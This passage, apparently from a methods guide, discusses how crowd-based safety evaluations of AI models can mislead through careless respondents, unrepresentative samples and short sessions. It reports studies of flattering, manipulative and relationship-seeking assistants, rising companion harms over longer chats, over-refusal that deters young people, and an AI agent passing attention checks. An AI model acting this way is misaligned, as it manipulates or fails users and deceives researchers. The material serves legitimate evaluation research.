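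Pew's trap questions give a rough idea of the size of this error. Almost nobody has really visited the space station, so *r* is close to zero and the measured rate is nearly all *pq*. That rate ranged from 6 to 10 per cent across the four traps. A developer who asked the same sample about a harm that never happened might have measured a similar rate. The people Pew flagged fell for a little under half of the traps on average, so a *q* of 50 per cent is plausible.

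This error has produced alarming results in ordinary surveys. A 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov seemed to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong. A 2020 study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but other researchers who tried to replicate it found serious problems with the data.

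Figures for particular groups can be worse. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes a survey in which 12 per cent of adults under 30 and 24 per cent of people who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew found that bogus respondents are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers often look for people in those groups. If a crowd evaluation found that an assistant harmed young users unusually often, the developer would need to check that those users were really young and had read the question.

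Careless answers don't always exaggerate harm. Rearranging the formula shows when they do:

measured rate − true rate = *p*(*q* − *r*)

The measured rate is too high if careless participants report the harm more often than it happens, and too low if they report it less often. The form of the question can change the direction of the error. Someone who clicks "yes" to everything will report threats that never happened, but the same person may leave an empty box for complaints blank. If 30 per cent of participants left the box blank whatever happened, a true rate of 1 per cent would appear as 0.7 per cent.

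Unlike ordinary surveys, chat studies produce a transcript that can be checked against participants' reports. Researchers can read the 26 conversations in which people reported a threat and find that 25 contain none. This check works for threats and insults, but not for private effects such as loneliness. It also corrects only false reports. Researchers have to read a random sample of the other conversations to find harms that careless participants failed to mention.

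### What attention checks catch and miss

An attention check catches people who didn't read that question, but it may also catch careful people who had a momentary lapse or understood the question differently. In one check, Peer and colleagues showed participants a statement that they were not paying attention to the survey and failed anyone who chose an answer other than "strongly disagree", so a careful person who merely disagreed would have failed. On Prolific, 81 per cent of participants correctly summarised the instructions for two tasks but only 69 per cent passed both attention checks, so at least 12 per cent understood the instructions and still failed a check.

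Checks also miss people. Experienced participants may recognise the usual ones and read only those questions carefully, and Westwood's agent passed almost every one.

Checking for very fast completion or identical answers is also common, but Mercer writes that this fails to detect most bogus respondents. Consistent answers can even be a sign of carelessness. Peer and colleagues used a questionnaire with some statements reversed, so a consistent person would have to agree with some and disagree with others. Among the MTurk participants who had failed an attention check, its reliability was −0.12, where 1 means that the answers fit together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. On a second questionnaire with no reversed statements, reliability among the same people was between 0.79 and 0.88, probably because many had given similar answers throughout. A safety questionnaire should therefore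 include statements in both directions, such as "the assistant respected my decision" and "the assistant pushed me towards its own view".

None of this shows whether participants engaged with the assistant. More than 99 per cent of people in *ChatBench* passed the attention check, but passing it doesn't show how carefully they read the chatbot's replies. A question about the conversation, such as which option the assistant recommended, would be more informative, although the assistant can affect who answers it correctly.

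### Excluding people after the chat can undo the randomisation

Excluding dropouts or suspected chatbot users can bias a randomised comparison, and so can excluding people who fail an attention check after the chat.

Suppose two assistants each talk to 400 patient people and 100 impatient ones, and give equally bad advice. Thirty per cent of the patient people and 60 per cent of the impatient ones follow it, so the true rate is 36 per cent for each assistant. The second assistant's longer replies bore its impatient participants, and half of them fail an attention check after the chat. The researchers exclude those 50 people, 30 of whom had followed the advice, so the second assistant's rate falls to 150 out of 450, or 33 per cent. It looks safer than the first only because the researchers excluded some of the people most likely to follow bad advice.

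The simplest protection is to check participants' attention before assigning them to an assistant, so that the assistant they get cannot affect who passes. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026), which covers 13,053 people, found that putting two attention checks early in a study improved answer quality without making the samples less representative.

Early checks can't identify people who lose interest later. Researchers can still measure attention after the chat if they keep everyone in the main comparison, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with suspected chatbot users. They should also report how many people in each group failed the later check, since the assistant may have caused a large difference.

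Researchers who exclude participants can calculate how much the exclusions could have changed the results. Cheng and colleagues excluded 32 people and kept about 400 in each group. Even if all 32 had come from one group and given the most extreme answers possible, including them would have moved that group's average by less than half a point on the seven-point scale. The exclusions therefore can't account for the one-point gap in how right people felt. They could account for most of the half-point gap in willingness to make amends, but only in that very unlikely case.

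## Who takes part and who is missing

The results of a crowd evaluation apply only to people like its participants, even if every participant reads carefully and answers honestly. Crowdsourcing platforms attract adults who are comfortable online and willing to do short tasks for small payments. An assistant's users are a broader group, and the people it could harm most may be rare or absent on these platforms.

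### Users and participants compared

The best recent figures on American chatbot users come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew drew them from its probability panel, whose members it picks at random instead of letting people sign up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of US adults use chatbots and 24 per cent use them daily. A companion article, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), breaks the figures down.

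| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Use one for emotional support | Use one for companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 10% | 4% |

*Chatbot use among US adults, February 2026.*

Older people are less likely to use a chatbot, but roughly 23 per cent of American adults are 65 or over, so at the usage rates reported by the Pew Research Center they still make up about one in nine of the country's chatbot users. Use also varies with income, with 66 per cent of people with upper incomes using chatbots, compared with 41 per cent of those with lower incomes (Pew Research Center, 2026).

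Even these figures are uncertain. Pew reaches people who are rarely online by recruiting by post and interviewing some people by telephone, but its cumulative response rate after refusals and dropouts was 3 per cent. The results also depend on how the question is worded. beSpacific's *How many Americans are using AI and how?* describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57 per cent had used AI tools. The figure is probably this high because the survey asked about more than chatbots.

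Prolific's participants come mostly from a few rich English-speaking countries. Sehgal and colleagues report 101,954 active participants in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Prolific's *Product Updates* puts the worldwide pool at over 245,000. If the two counts date from about the same time, roughly two-thirds of the pool is in those three countries.

Participants are also unusually well educated. In April 2023, 57.7 per cent of active Prolific members in Britain and the US had degrees, according to *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, compared with about 40 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 in those countries. *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* reports that MTurk participants are younger and better educated than the American public but have lower incomes. If education helps people spot bad advice, such samples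 will make an assistant look safer than it is.

Prolific participants seem to use AI more than the general public but may use it less than an assistant's real users, so a study open to everyone on Prolific could fail to represent either group. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 500 participants in September 2026, 63.4 per cent used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32.2 per cent used it daily. In Pew's data, about half of American chatbot users use one every day. Most of the people in the Prolific survey lived in Britain, so comparisons with Pew's data are rough.

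The gap is wider if a developer's claim is about conversations rather than people. About a third of American chatbot users use one several times a day or more. If each of them had 20 conversations a week and the other users had three each, that third would account for about three-quarters of all conversations.

### What quotas can fix

Researchers often set quotas, which limit how many people of each age, sex or ethnicity can take part. Quotas work only if the platform has enough people to fill them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) aimed for 5,000 Prolific participants who matched the US population, but had too few people over 65 because the platform had trouble finding them.

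A sample that meets its quotas can also differ from the public in other ways. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a test of a chatbot that helps Germans decide how to vote, with recruitment targets for six combinations of education and sex. The 331 participants still had a median age of 30 and leaned further left than the public, and 88 per cent had used Wahl-O-Mat, a popular online voting guide, compared with an estimated 37 per cent of eligible voters. A chatbot could therefore have done well in this study even if it confused people who had never used a voting guide.

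Some suppliers provide more representative samples. In the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, a sample from the polling company Ipsos closely matched the US census on age, sex, race, region, education and income. The Prolific sample matched closely on age and sex and roughly on race. Researchers can also recruit older people outside Prolific. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, the average age was 37 on Prolific and 64 in a sample from the survey company Qualtrics. The Dutch research institute Centerdata supplied the 1,388 participants for *LLMs for health* (2026). Their average age was 51, and the oldest was 97.

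### Different raters, different results

Two datasets from before 2025 established that researchers should record who their raters are. DICES, from 2023, pairs safety judgements with information about the raters, so researchers can compare groups instead of averaging away their disagreements. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, similarly links people's ratings of their own live conversations with language models to information about the raters. Petrova and colleagues cite PRISM as showing that safety training needs feedback from diverse people.

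Comparisons between groups need many raters as well as many ratings. Dividing the 173 raters in DICES-990 by country, sex and three age bands would leave about 14 people in each group. Having those 14 people judge more conversations would measure their own opinions more precisely, but would still give only a rough estimate of what similar people think.

Petrova and colleagues recruited far more raters for HUMAINE, which compared 28 models from 2025 and earlier. They divided recruitment into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group. Because one person belongs to several groups, they used a statistical model to estimate how much each characteristic contributed to raters' preferences.

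Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A developer who tested only young adults could have chosen a model that older people liked much less.

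Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of HUMAINE's lower-placed models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move a model several places. But that problem affects all three characteristics and doesn't obviously explain why age had about twice the effect of the others. The oldest age group also puts people of 55 and 85 together, which may hide even larger differences.

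HUMAINE provides much less evidence about safety. Participants declared a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 per cent when judging the models overall. The models may have been equally safe, or conversations about sport and cooking may have given participants nothing to judge. Petrova and colleagues recommend giving people more specific scenarios, such as asking for high-stakes advice. Their results show that age affects which assistant people prefer, but don't show whether older and younger people would disagree about which one is dangerous.

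### Weighting corrects for people who are scarce

If a sample has too few people from some group, researchers can give each of them more weight. Suppose that 10 per cent of an assistant's users are especially vulnerable. The assistant harms 4 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, so the true rate of harm is

0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.85%

In a sample where only 2 per cent of participants are vulnerable, the measured rate is

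0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.57%

A researcher who knows the true share can correct this by counting each vulnerable participant five times (10/2) and each of the others about 0.92 times (90/98). That brings the rate back to 0.85 per cent. If the sample has no vulnerable people, the measured rate is 0.5 per cent, and weighting can't correct it because there are no vulnerable participants to count more heavily.

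Weighting is risky even for the sample in which 2 per cent of participants are vulnerable. Out of 1,000 participants, only 20 would be vulnerable, and there is a 44 per cent chance that the assistant would harm none of them. The weighted rate would then be about 0.45 per cent, which is less accurate than the unweighted rate. If the assistant harmed one of them, the weighted rate would be 0.95 per cent. The weighted rate would be right on average over many such studies, but most developers run only one.

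It is better to recruit extra people from the vulnerable group and then give each of them less weight. With 300 vulnerable participants out of 1,000, a researcher could expect about 12 cases of harm among them, enough for a reasonable estimate. Pew does this for Asian Americans, inviting all those on its panel and then weighting them to match their share of the population.

To weight a group correctly, researchers also need to know its true share. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to the US and UK censuses by age, ethnicity and politics, so the results describe the public rather than the users of any particular assistant. They didn't weight by gender, education or income. A developer may know its users' ages and countries, but it probably doesn't know how many are lonely.

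Finally, weighting assumes that participants resemble non-participants in the same group. This is doubtful for older people. Only 6 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew they were very or extremely confident about using chatbots, and a 75-year-old who regularly completes studies on Prolific is probably among them. Giving that person's ratings more weight does not make them represent older people who find the technology bewildering.

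When a group is missing altogether, a developer can limit the claim to the people studied or give a range for all users. In the example, the rate for all users could be from 0.45 to 10.45 per cent, depending on whether the assistant harms none or all of the missing tenth. If other evidence showed that the assistant harms at most one in ten of them, the upper limit would fall to 1.45 per cent.

### The people researchers seldom recruit

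Even a representative sample can miss a rare group. Suppose one user in 1,000 is going through a mental health crisis. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain one such person on average, but more than a third of these samples would contain none.

In practice they are even less likely to take part. Someone who is suicidal or in a psychotic episode probably won't sign up for a 20-minute survey, and an ethics board would have good reason to object to recruiting them.

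Children and teenagers are missing because researchers usually exclude them. Pew surveys adults, Sehgal and colleagues recruited adults, and *LLMs for health* removed six people for being under 18. Yet a survey cited in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) found that 72 per cent of American teenagers had used AI companions. Cha and colleagues explain why young people are hard to study directly. Researchers often need a parent's consent, which makes those at highest risk the least likely to take part. Children may also hide sensitive information if they aren't sure it will stay private. Parents are a poor substitute because their wishes sometimes differ from their children's, for example on privacy.

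Heavy users are easier to find. *Digital Companionship* (2025) sought people who had spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or the companion app Replika for at least a month. It advertised on Facebook, Reddit and Discord as well as Prolific, and analysed 202 people. But heavy users are not necessarily isolated, and members of an online community may be less isolated than people who talk only to the app. The usage requirement would also have excluded people who gave up the app after a bad experience.

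Weighting the data cannot make up for missing speakers of smaller languages. The 109 participants in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) came from 19 countries, but all of them had to be fluent in English. A study conducted in English collects no replies in Yoruba or Icelandic, so it cannot show whether the assistant's safety training works less well in those languages. To test that, the developer has to recruit people who speak those languages and let them talk to the assistant in them.

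### Experts and forum posts as stand-ins

Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, instead of recruiting the young people themselves. They studied documented cases of harm to children and used a language model to generate 100 scenarios, from which they chose 12 covering dangers such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders. They sent each simulated young person's message to real chatbots and picked two contrasting replies. Each practitioner reviewed two or three scenarios and judged whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off.

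The practitioners found replies that seemed appropriate but could make things worse. They also valued some behaviors that a check for forbidden content would miss, such as asking about the child's circumstances and directing the child to a trusted person. Cha and colleagues point out that many safety tests count a refusal as a success, although it may discourage a young person who was already reluctant to ask for help.

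This is good evidence about which kinds of reply to worry about, but it can't show how often chatbots give them, because the researchers chose the replies to differ in length, in whether they refused and in whether they recommended outside help. Each scenario contained only one message and one reply, so practitioners could not see whether a child who got a clumsy answer would explain further or end the chat. Cha and colleagues treat the practitioners' opinions as one source of evidence among several, since clinicians disagree with one another.

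In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified 50 types of risk to older users from 1,000 posts on a Reddit forum about elder care, 25 reports of AI incidents and six earlier studies. For example, instructions for repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark may be acceptable for a young adult but dangerous for someone with poor balance. Three researchers wrote 500 prompts based on these risks, and a language model generated thousands more.

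Fan and colleagues then gave 500 of the prompts to ten models, the newest from late 2025. They counted a reply as safe only if it acknowledged the danger to an older person and did not encourage it. By this standard, 10.2 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unsafe, compared with 43.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's. More than two-thirds of GPT-5.1's unsafe replies failed only one of the two requirements, so some may have given sensible advice without mentioning age. Because every prompt described a risky situation, the 43.8 per cent figure does not measure how often an older person would get an unsafe reply in ordinary use.

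The researchers recruited 60 people on Prolific, only to check the labels. Each of 100 prompts and 100 replies received 20 judgements, and the majority agreed closely with the researchers (0.78 for prompts and 0.81 for replies, after correcting for chance), so the labels make sense to other people. The Reddit posts can't show whether an older user would follow the advice and climb the ladder, since many people in a forum about elder care are there because they look after somebody else.

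### When an effect carries over to other people

Experiments with unrepresentative samples have often given the right answer. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports that Berinsky and colleagues reproduced well-known biases in judgement on MTurk, although MTurk's participants then included very few older adults. It also reports that Crump and colleagues found much the same results for timed tasks on MTurk as with traditional samples.

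The reason is that an experiment compares two groups of similar participants. Suppose an assistant has an effect *G* on the members of some group and an effect *H* on everyone else. If the group makes up a share *s* of the sample and a share *t* of the users, the error in the average effect is

(*s* − *t*)(*G* − *H*)

When the effect is the same for everybody, *G* − *H* is zero and the error disappears, even if the sample is unrepresentative. For example, older people might start out more certain than younger people that they were right in a quarrel. If a flattering assistant makes both groups one point more certain, a study of only young people will still find the correct effect.

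Moderate differences between users don't necessarily distort the average much either. If flattery adds three points for a tenth of users and one point for the rest, the true average is 1.2. A study that missed that tenth would report 1.0, which is close enough for many purposes. A developer claiming that harm is rare has much less room for error. In the weighting example, missing a tenth of users reduced the measured rate from 0.85 to 0.5 per cent.

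Effects found in a crowdsourced sample are most likely to hold for other people when they are brief and depend on something most people share, such as finding a shorter explanation easier to remember. Researchers can look for differences between groups even in a lopsided sample. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) had 1,725 American participants from Prolific, of whom 49.0 per cent were Democrats and 20.1 per cent Republicans. That still left about 350 Republicans, and about 300 people who had never used a conversational AI, to compare with the rest.

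Such comparisons need large samples, though. With two groups of equal size, a study needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between the groups' effects as to detect an average effect of the same size, and about 16 times as many if the difference is half as large. If a study of 400 people finds no significant difference between old and young participants, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

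There are good reasons to expect some effects of assistants to vary from person to person. Assistants adjust their replies to the user, so different people may not receive the same treatment. In Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, the Indian participants behaved differently from the British and American ones. Knowledge of the subject probably matters too. A nurse may catch a wrong dose that a novice would accept, or may be too busy to check. Yet in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and classed the participants in 20 of them as novices.

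Dependence and delusions are the least promising cases, because the harm probably falls on a minority who react differently from everyone else. Suppose a companion chatbot improves the mood of nine users in ten by 0.2 points and worsens the tenth user's by 1 point. The average effect is a gain of 0.08 points, so the developer could truthfully say that the chatbot improves mood on average, even though it makes one user in ten considerably unhappier.

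## Short sessions and assigned tasks

Even if researchers recruit the right people, they can miss harms because most participants talk to the assistant once, for a few minutes, about a subject the researchers chose. People don't come to depend on a chatbot in ten minutes, and a false belief may take hold only after an assistant has confirmed it many times. Participants may also have no stake in the assigned subject. Someone told to discuss a strained friendship may not have one, so the answer matters less to them than to someone about to lose a friend.

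### Minutes of testing and months of use

Sessions are short even when participants can stay longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with language models meant to change their minds. Participants could leave after two turns (a turn is one message and the reply) or continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the median was six turns and 14 minutes. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies required at least five exchanges.

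Many real conversations are no longer than that, but people have far more of them. About half of American chatbot users use one every day. The heavy users in *Digital Companionship* spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika, or more than 20 nine-minute sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out in their paper on interaction harms that the cases leading to lawsuits and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry involved sustained use of companion chatbots.

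### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on?

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A crowd evaluation limited to seven turns could not detect that problem if it began at turn 100.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI companions behave over the first few turns. Ten models, all but one from 2025 or 2026, played companions to simulated users who pushed them towards a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulating or controlling the user. An LLM then judged whether the companion had done it. The study ran separate sets of conversations at four lengths.

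| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| Average of all ten | 9.8 | 19.7 | 25.1 | 28.1 |

*Conversations in which the companion showed the harmful behaviour, in per cent.*

The rise doesn't prove that safeguards weaken, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail even if the risk in each turn stays the same. Liao and colleagues also recorded when failures began in seven-turn conversations, which allows a rough check. About 4.6 per cent of all the conversations first became unsafe in turn 1, about 5.6 per cent in each of turns 2 and 3, 3.9 per cent in each of turns 4 and 5, and 2.2 per cent in each of turns 6 and 7. New failures became rarer after the third turn, perhaps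 because the conversations most likely to go wrong had already done so.

A test of single replies would still have missed the five-sixths of these failures that began after the first turn. A crowd session of ordinary length could catch many of them, because seven turns is about average. But seven turns is too short to confirm or rule out the deterioration that OpenAI described. To look for it, a developer has to test conversations as long as the ones it is worried about.

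### One conversation can have a lasting effect

The length of a session and the time until the last measurement are separate choices. Researchers can have participants hold one short conversation and ask them about its effects months later.

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion that GPT-4o had produced remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI persuaders with human ones, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

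Researchers can't safely extrapolate from one month to ten. If 40 per cent of an effect remained after one month and the effect kept shrinking at that rate, only about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months. In the second study, about 15 per cent of the effect remained after a median of ten months. The two studies used different models and comparison groups, so the contrast is rough, but it suggests that opinions drift back quickly at first and more slowly later.

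Participants may report a change of mind just after a conversation because they think the researchers want one. Delayed measurements also help with this problem. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue, a wish to satisfy the researchers is unlikely to explain a difference that persists for months.

Other effects fade completely. In the same project, an AI persuaded people to give Save the Children nearly 15 pence more of a £1 bonus, on average, than professional canvassers did. When the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the difference was 1.4 pence and not significant. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that conversations with the model's voice version had an effect of only 0.8 per cent a week later. That study concerned party preferences, which may be harder to shift than views on a single policy.

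A follow-up can also overturn the first result. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups, each using a different version of the assistant, discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a ninth talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. With only the first session, the study would have reported a small harm, and it could have measured whether people intended to follow the advice but not how many did.

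About 76 per cent of people who discussed a problem later said they had followed the assistant's advice. That figure is less striking because 60 per cent of those who talked about hobbies said the same. Both figures are unverified self-reports.

### What several weeks of use revealed

A follow-up after one conversation can't show whether the effects of many conversations add up, so some studies have people use the assistant repeatedly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* also describes it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, studied assistants that try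 to form a relationship with their user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one, a challenging one and no assistant. Google DeepMind's five-day study of personalised assistants, by Akbulut and colleagues, is shorter but measured people after every session.

| Trial | Use of the assistant | People at the start | Groups | Did not finish |
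|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 2,539 | 9 | 61% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | 2,028 | 20 | 10% |
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | 1,364 | 4 | 16% with AI, 10% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days | 1,107 | 3 | 10% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute session, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | 2,302 | 9 | About 5% |

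Fang and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The differences between the groups were tiny. For instance, people assigned personal subjects finished 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those who could discuss anything. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how long to talk, so the trial can't show that the extra use caused either problem.

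Even comparisons between randomised groups can be hard to interpret. Voice users appeared less dependent than text users once Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, but voice users also talked for longer. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes part of the harm the researchers were looking for. The trial also can't show what a single session would have found, because the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use.

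Kirk and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. In addition to the people in the month-long trial, 1,506 others had just one conversation and answered more questions a month later. The researchers altered Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to show five levels of relationship-seeking behavior. They also varied whether people discussed emotional or political subjects and whether the model had access to earlier conversations, producing the 20 groups.

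After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions slightly less and the others more. A developer who relied on a single session would therefore have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking versions in the long run.

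A single session would also have missed some of the most worrying results. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by nearly six points. After one conversation, the difference was about one point and not significant. Belief that AI is conscious followed the same pattern, rising by about five points over the month. After a month, 44 per cent of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after one conversation.

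These comparisons are not conclusive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them. The single-conversation group also answered the questions about companionship and consciousness a month later, when a short-lived effect could have faded. But the results fit the idea that people can want an assistant more even while they like it less.

Short-term improvements in mood can mislead in the same way. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that chatbots can make people happier, but it describes its results only as a baseline for short-term changes.

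A single session can sometimes give an early sign of a longer-term effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues first ran a separate experiment in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral assistant. Those given the flattering one expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. In the three-week trial that followed, people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real-life conversations than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The single-session result was consistent with this, but one session couldn't have measured how people's later conversations with friends went.

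The flattering assistant also narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from an AI and from friends and family. The effect appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so a shorter trial would probably have found it too.

In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose assistant had read a summary of their answers to an intake survey were less inclined to take its advice after the first session than people with an ordinary assistant, by 0.39 points. By the fifth session, days later, the estimated gap had halved. People assigned an assistant with a memory were also more cautious on the first day, before it had anything to remember, so the extra instructions given to both personalised versions may have put people off. Researchers running a one-day study would have seen only the initial gap and might have concluded that personalisation makes people more cautious.

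### Why a longer study can be less reliable

Longer studies give people more time to drop out. Suppose 10 per cent of those who finish a study have become dependent on the assistant. With 61 per cent dropout, as in Fang and colleagues' trial, the share among everyone who started could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if none of those who left became dependent, to 65 per cent, if all of them did. With 5 per cent dropout, as in Luettgau and colleagues' study, the range would be 9.5 to 14.5 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but conclusions from Fang and colleagues' trial depend far more on the assumption that the people who left resemble those who stayed.

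A chatbot would look safer if the people it upset left the study, but missing participants can also exaggerate a harm. Fang and colleagues excluded participants who skipped three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. People who easily lose interest in a chatbot are unlikely to become dependent on it, so this rule could have made dependence look more common than it was.

Equal dropout across groups is reassuring, but the comparison can still be biased if people leave for different reasons. Some people might leave one assistant because it bored them, and the same number might leave another because it upset them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups, but they still used the partial data from people who left, which is safer than analysing only those who finished.

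Pay keeps people in a study but makes dependence harder to recognise, because a participant who returns every day for a month may only want the money. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial seemed to be doing a job, since average daily use hardly changed over the four weeks and text users averaged an estimated 4.35 minutes, slightly less than the required five. Kirk and colleagues' goodbye task is more informative because people gave up their own time for it.

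Repeated questions can also affect the answers. Every Friday, Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose over the month, but mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the assistant, which wouldn't normally happen outside a study. The end of the trial may have caused some of the sadness, although it can't easily explain why people with a relationship-seeking version were sadder than the rest.

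People's reactions to an assistant also change as they get used to it, and not always in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood by their assistant as the weeks passed, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' participants felt slightly more understood by the flattering and neutral versions. The two teams used different models, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were discussing politics. Because these changes can go either way, a developer can't apply a standard correction for novelty to a one-day result.

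A longer trial also needs a comparison group because people's lives change while it is running. Loneliness fell slightly in Fang and colleagues' trial, but every group used a chatbot, and the researchers say the holidays or the time of year could explain the fall. Luettgau and colleagues found that symptoms of depression or anxiety became meaningfully worse in about 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group. Without the hobby group, a reader might have blamed the assistant's advice. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with American college students, examined whether a wellbeing app improved students' wellbeing or protected it from declining. If the app kept wellbeing steady while other students' fell during term, a trial without a comparison group would miss the benefit.

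The safeguards that make such trials ethical can hide harm. In a two-day pilot by Akbulut and colleagues, the model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they instructed it not to. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. Both decisions were right, but a developer can't use the results to claim that the same model is safe without those precautions.

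Surveys of existing users can cover longer periods, but they lose even more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The study adjusted statistically for those who didn't answer and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But it wasn't a randomised trial, so it can't show that the companions caused the lower wellbeing.

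### Subjects that participants did not choose

The long trials differ in how much choice they gave people. Akbulut and colleagues set a subject each day, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. Kirk and colleagues let people choose from 25 subjects. Luettgau and colleagues let people bring a problem of their own, as long as it concerned health, work or relationships.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of assigning subjects by letting a third of their participants discuss anything. Those people talked for about six minutes a day, roughly a minute longer than people with assigned subjects. After adjustment for time, people assigned personal subjects were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those with a free choice, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Assigned subjects may have made the chatbot feel more like homework. But the groups also talked about different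 things, so the freedom to choose may not explain the difference in dependence.

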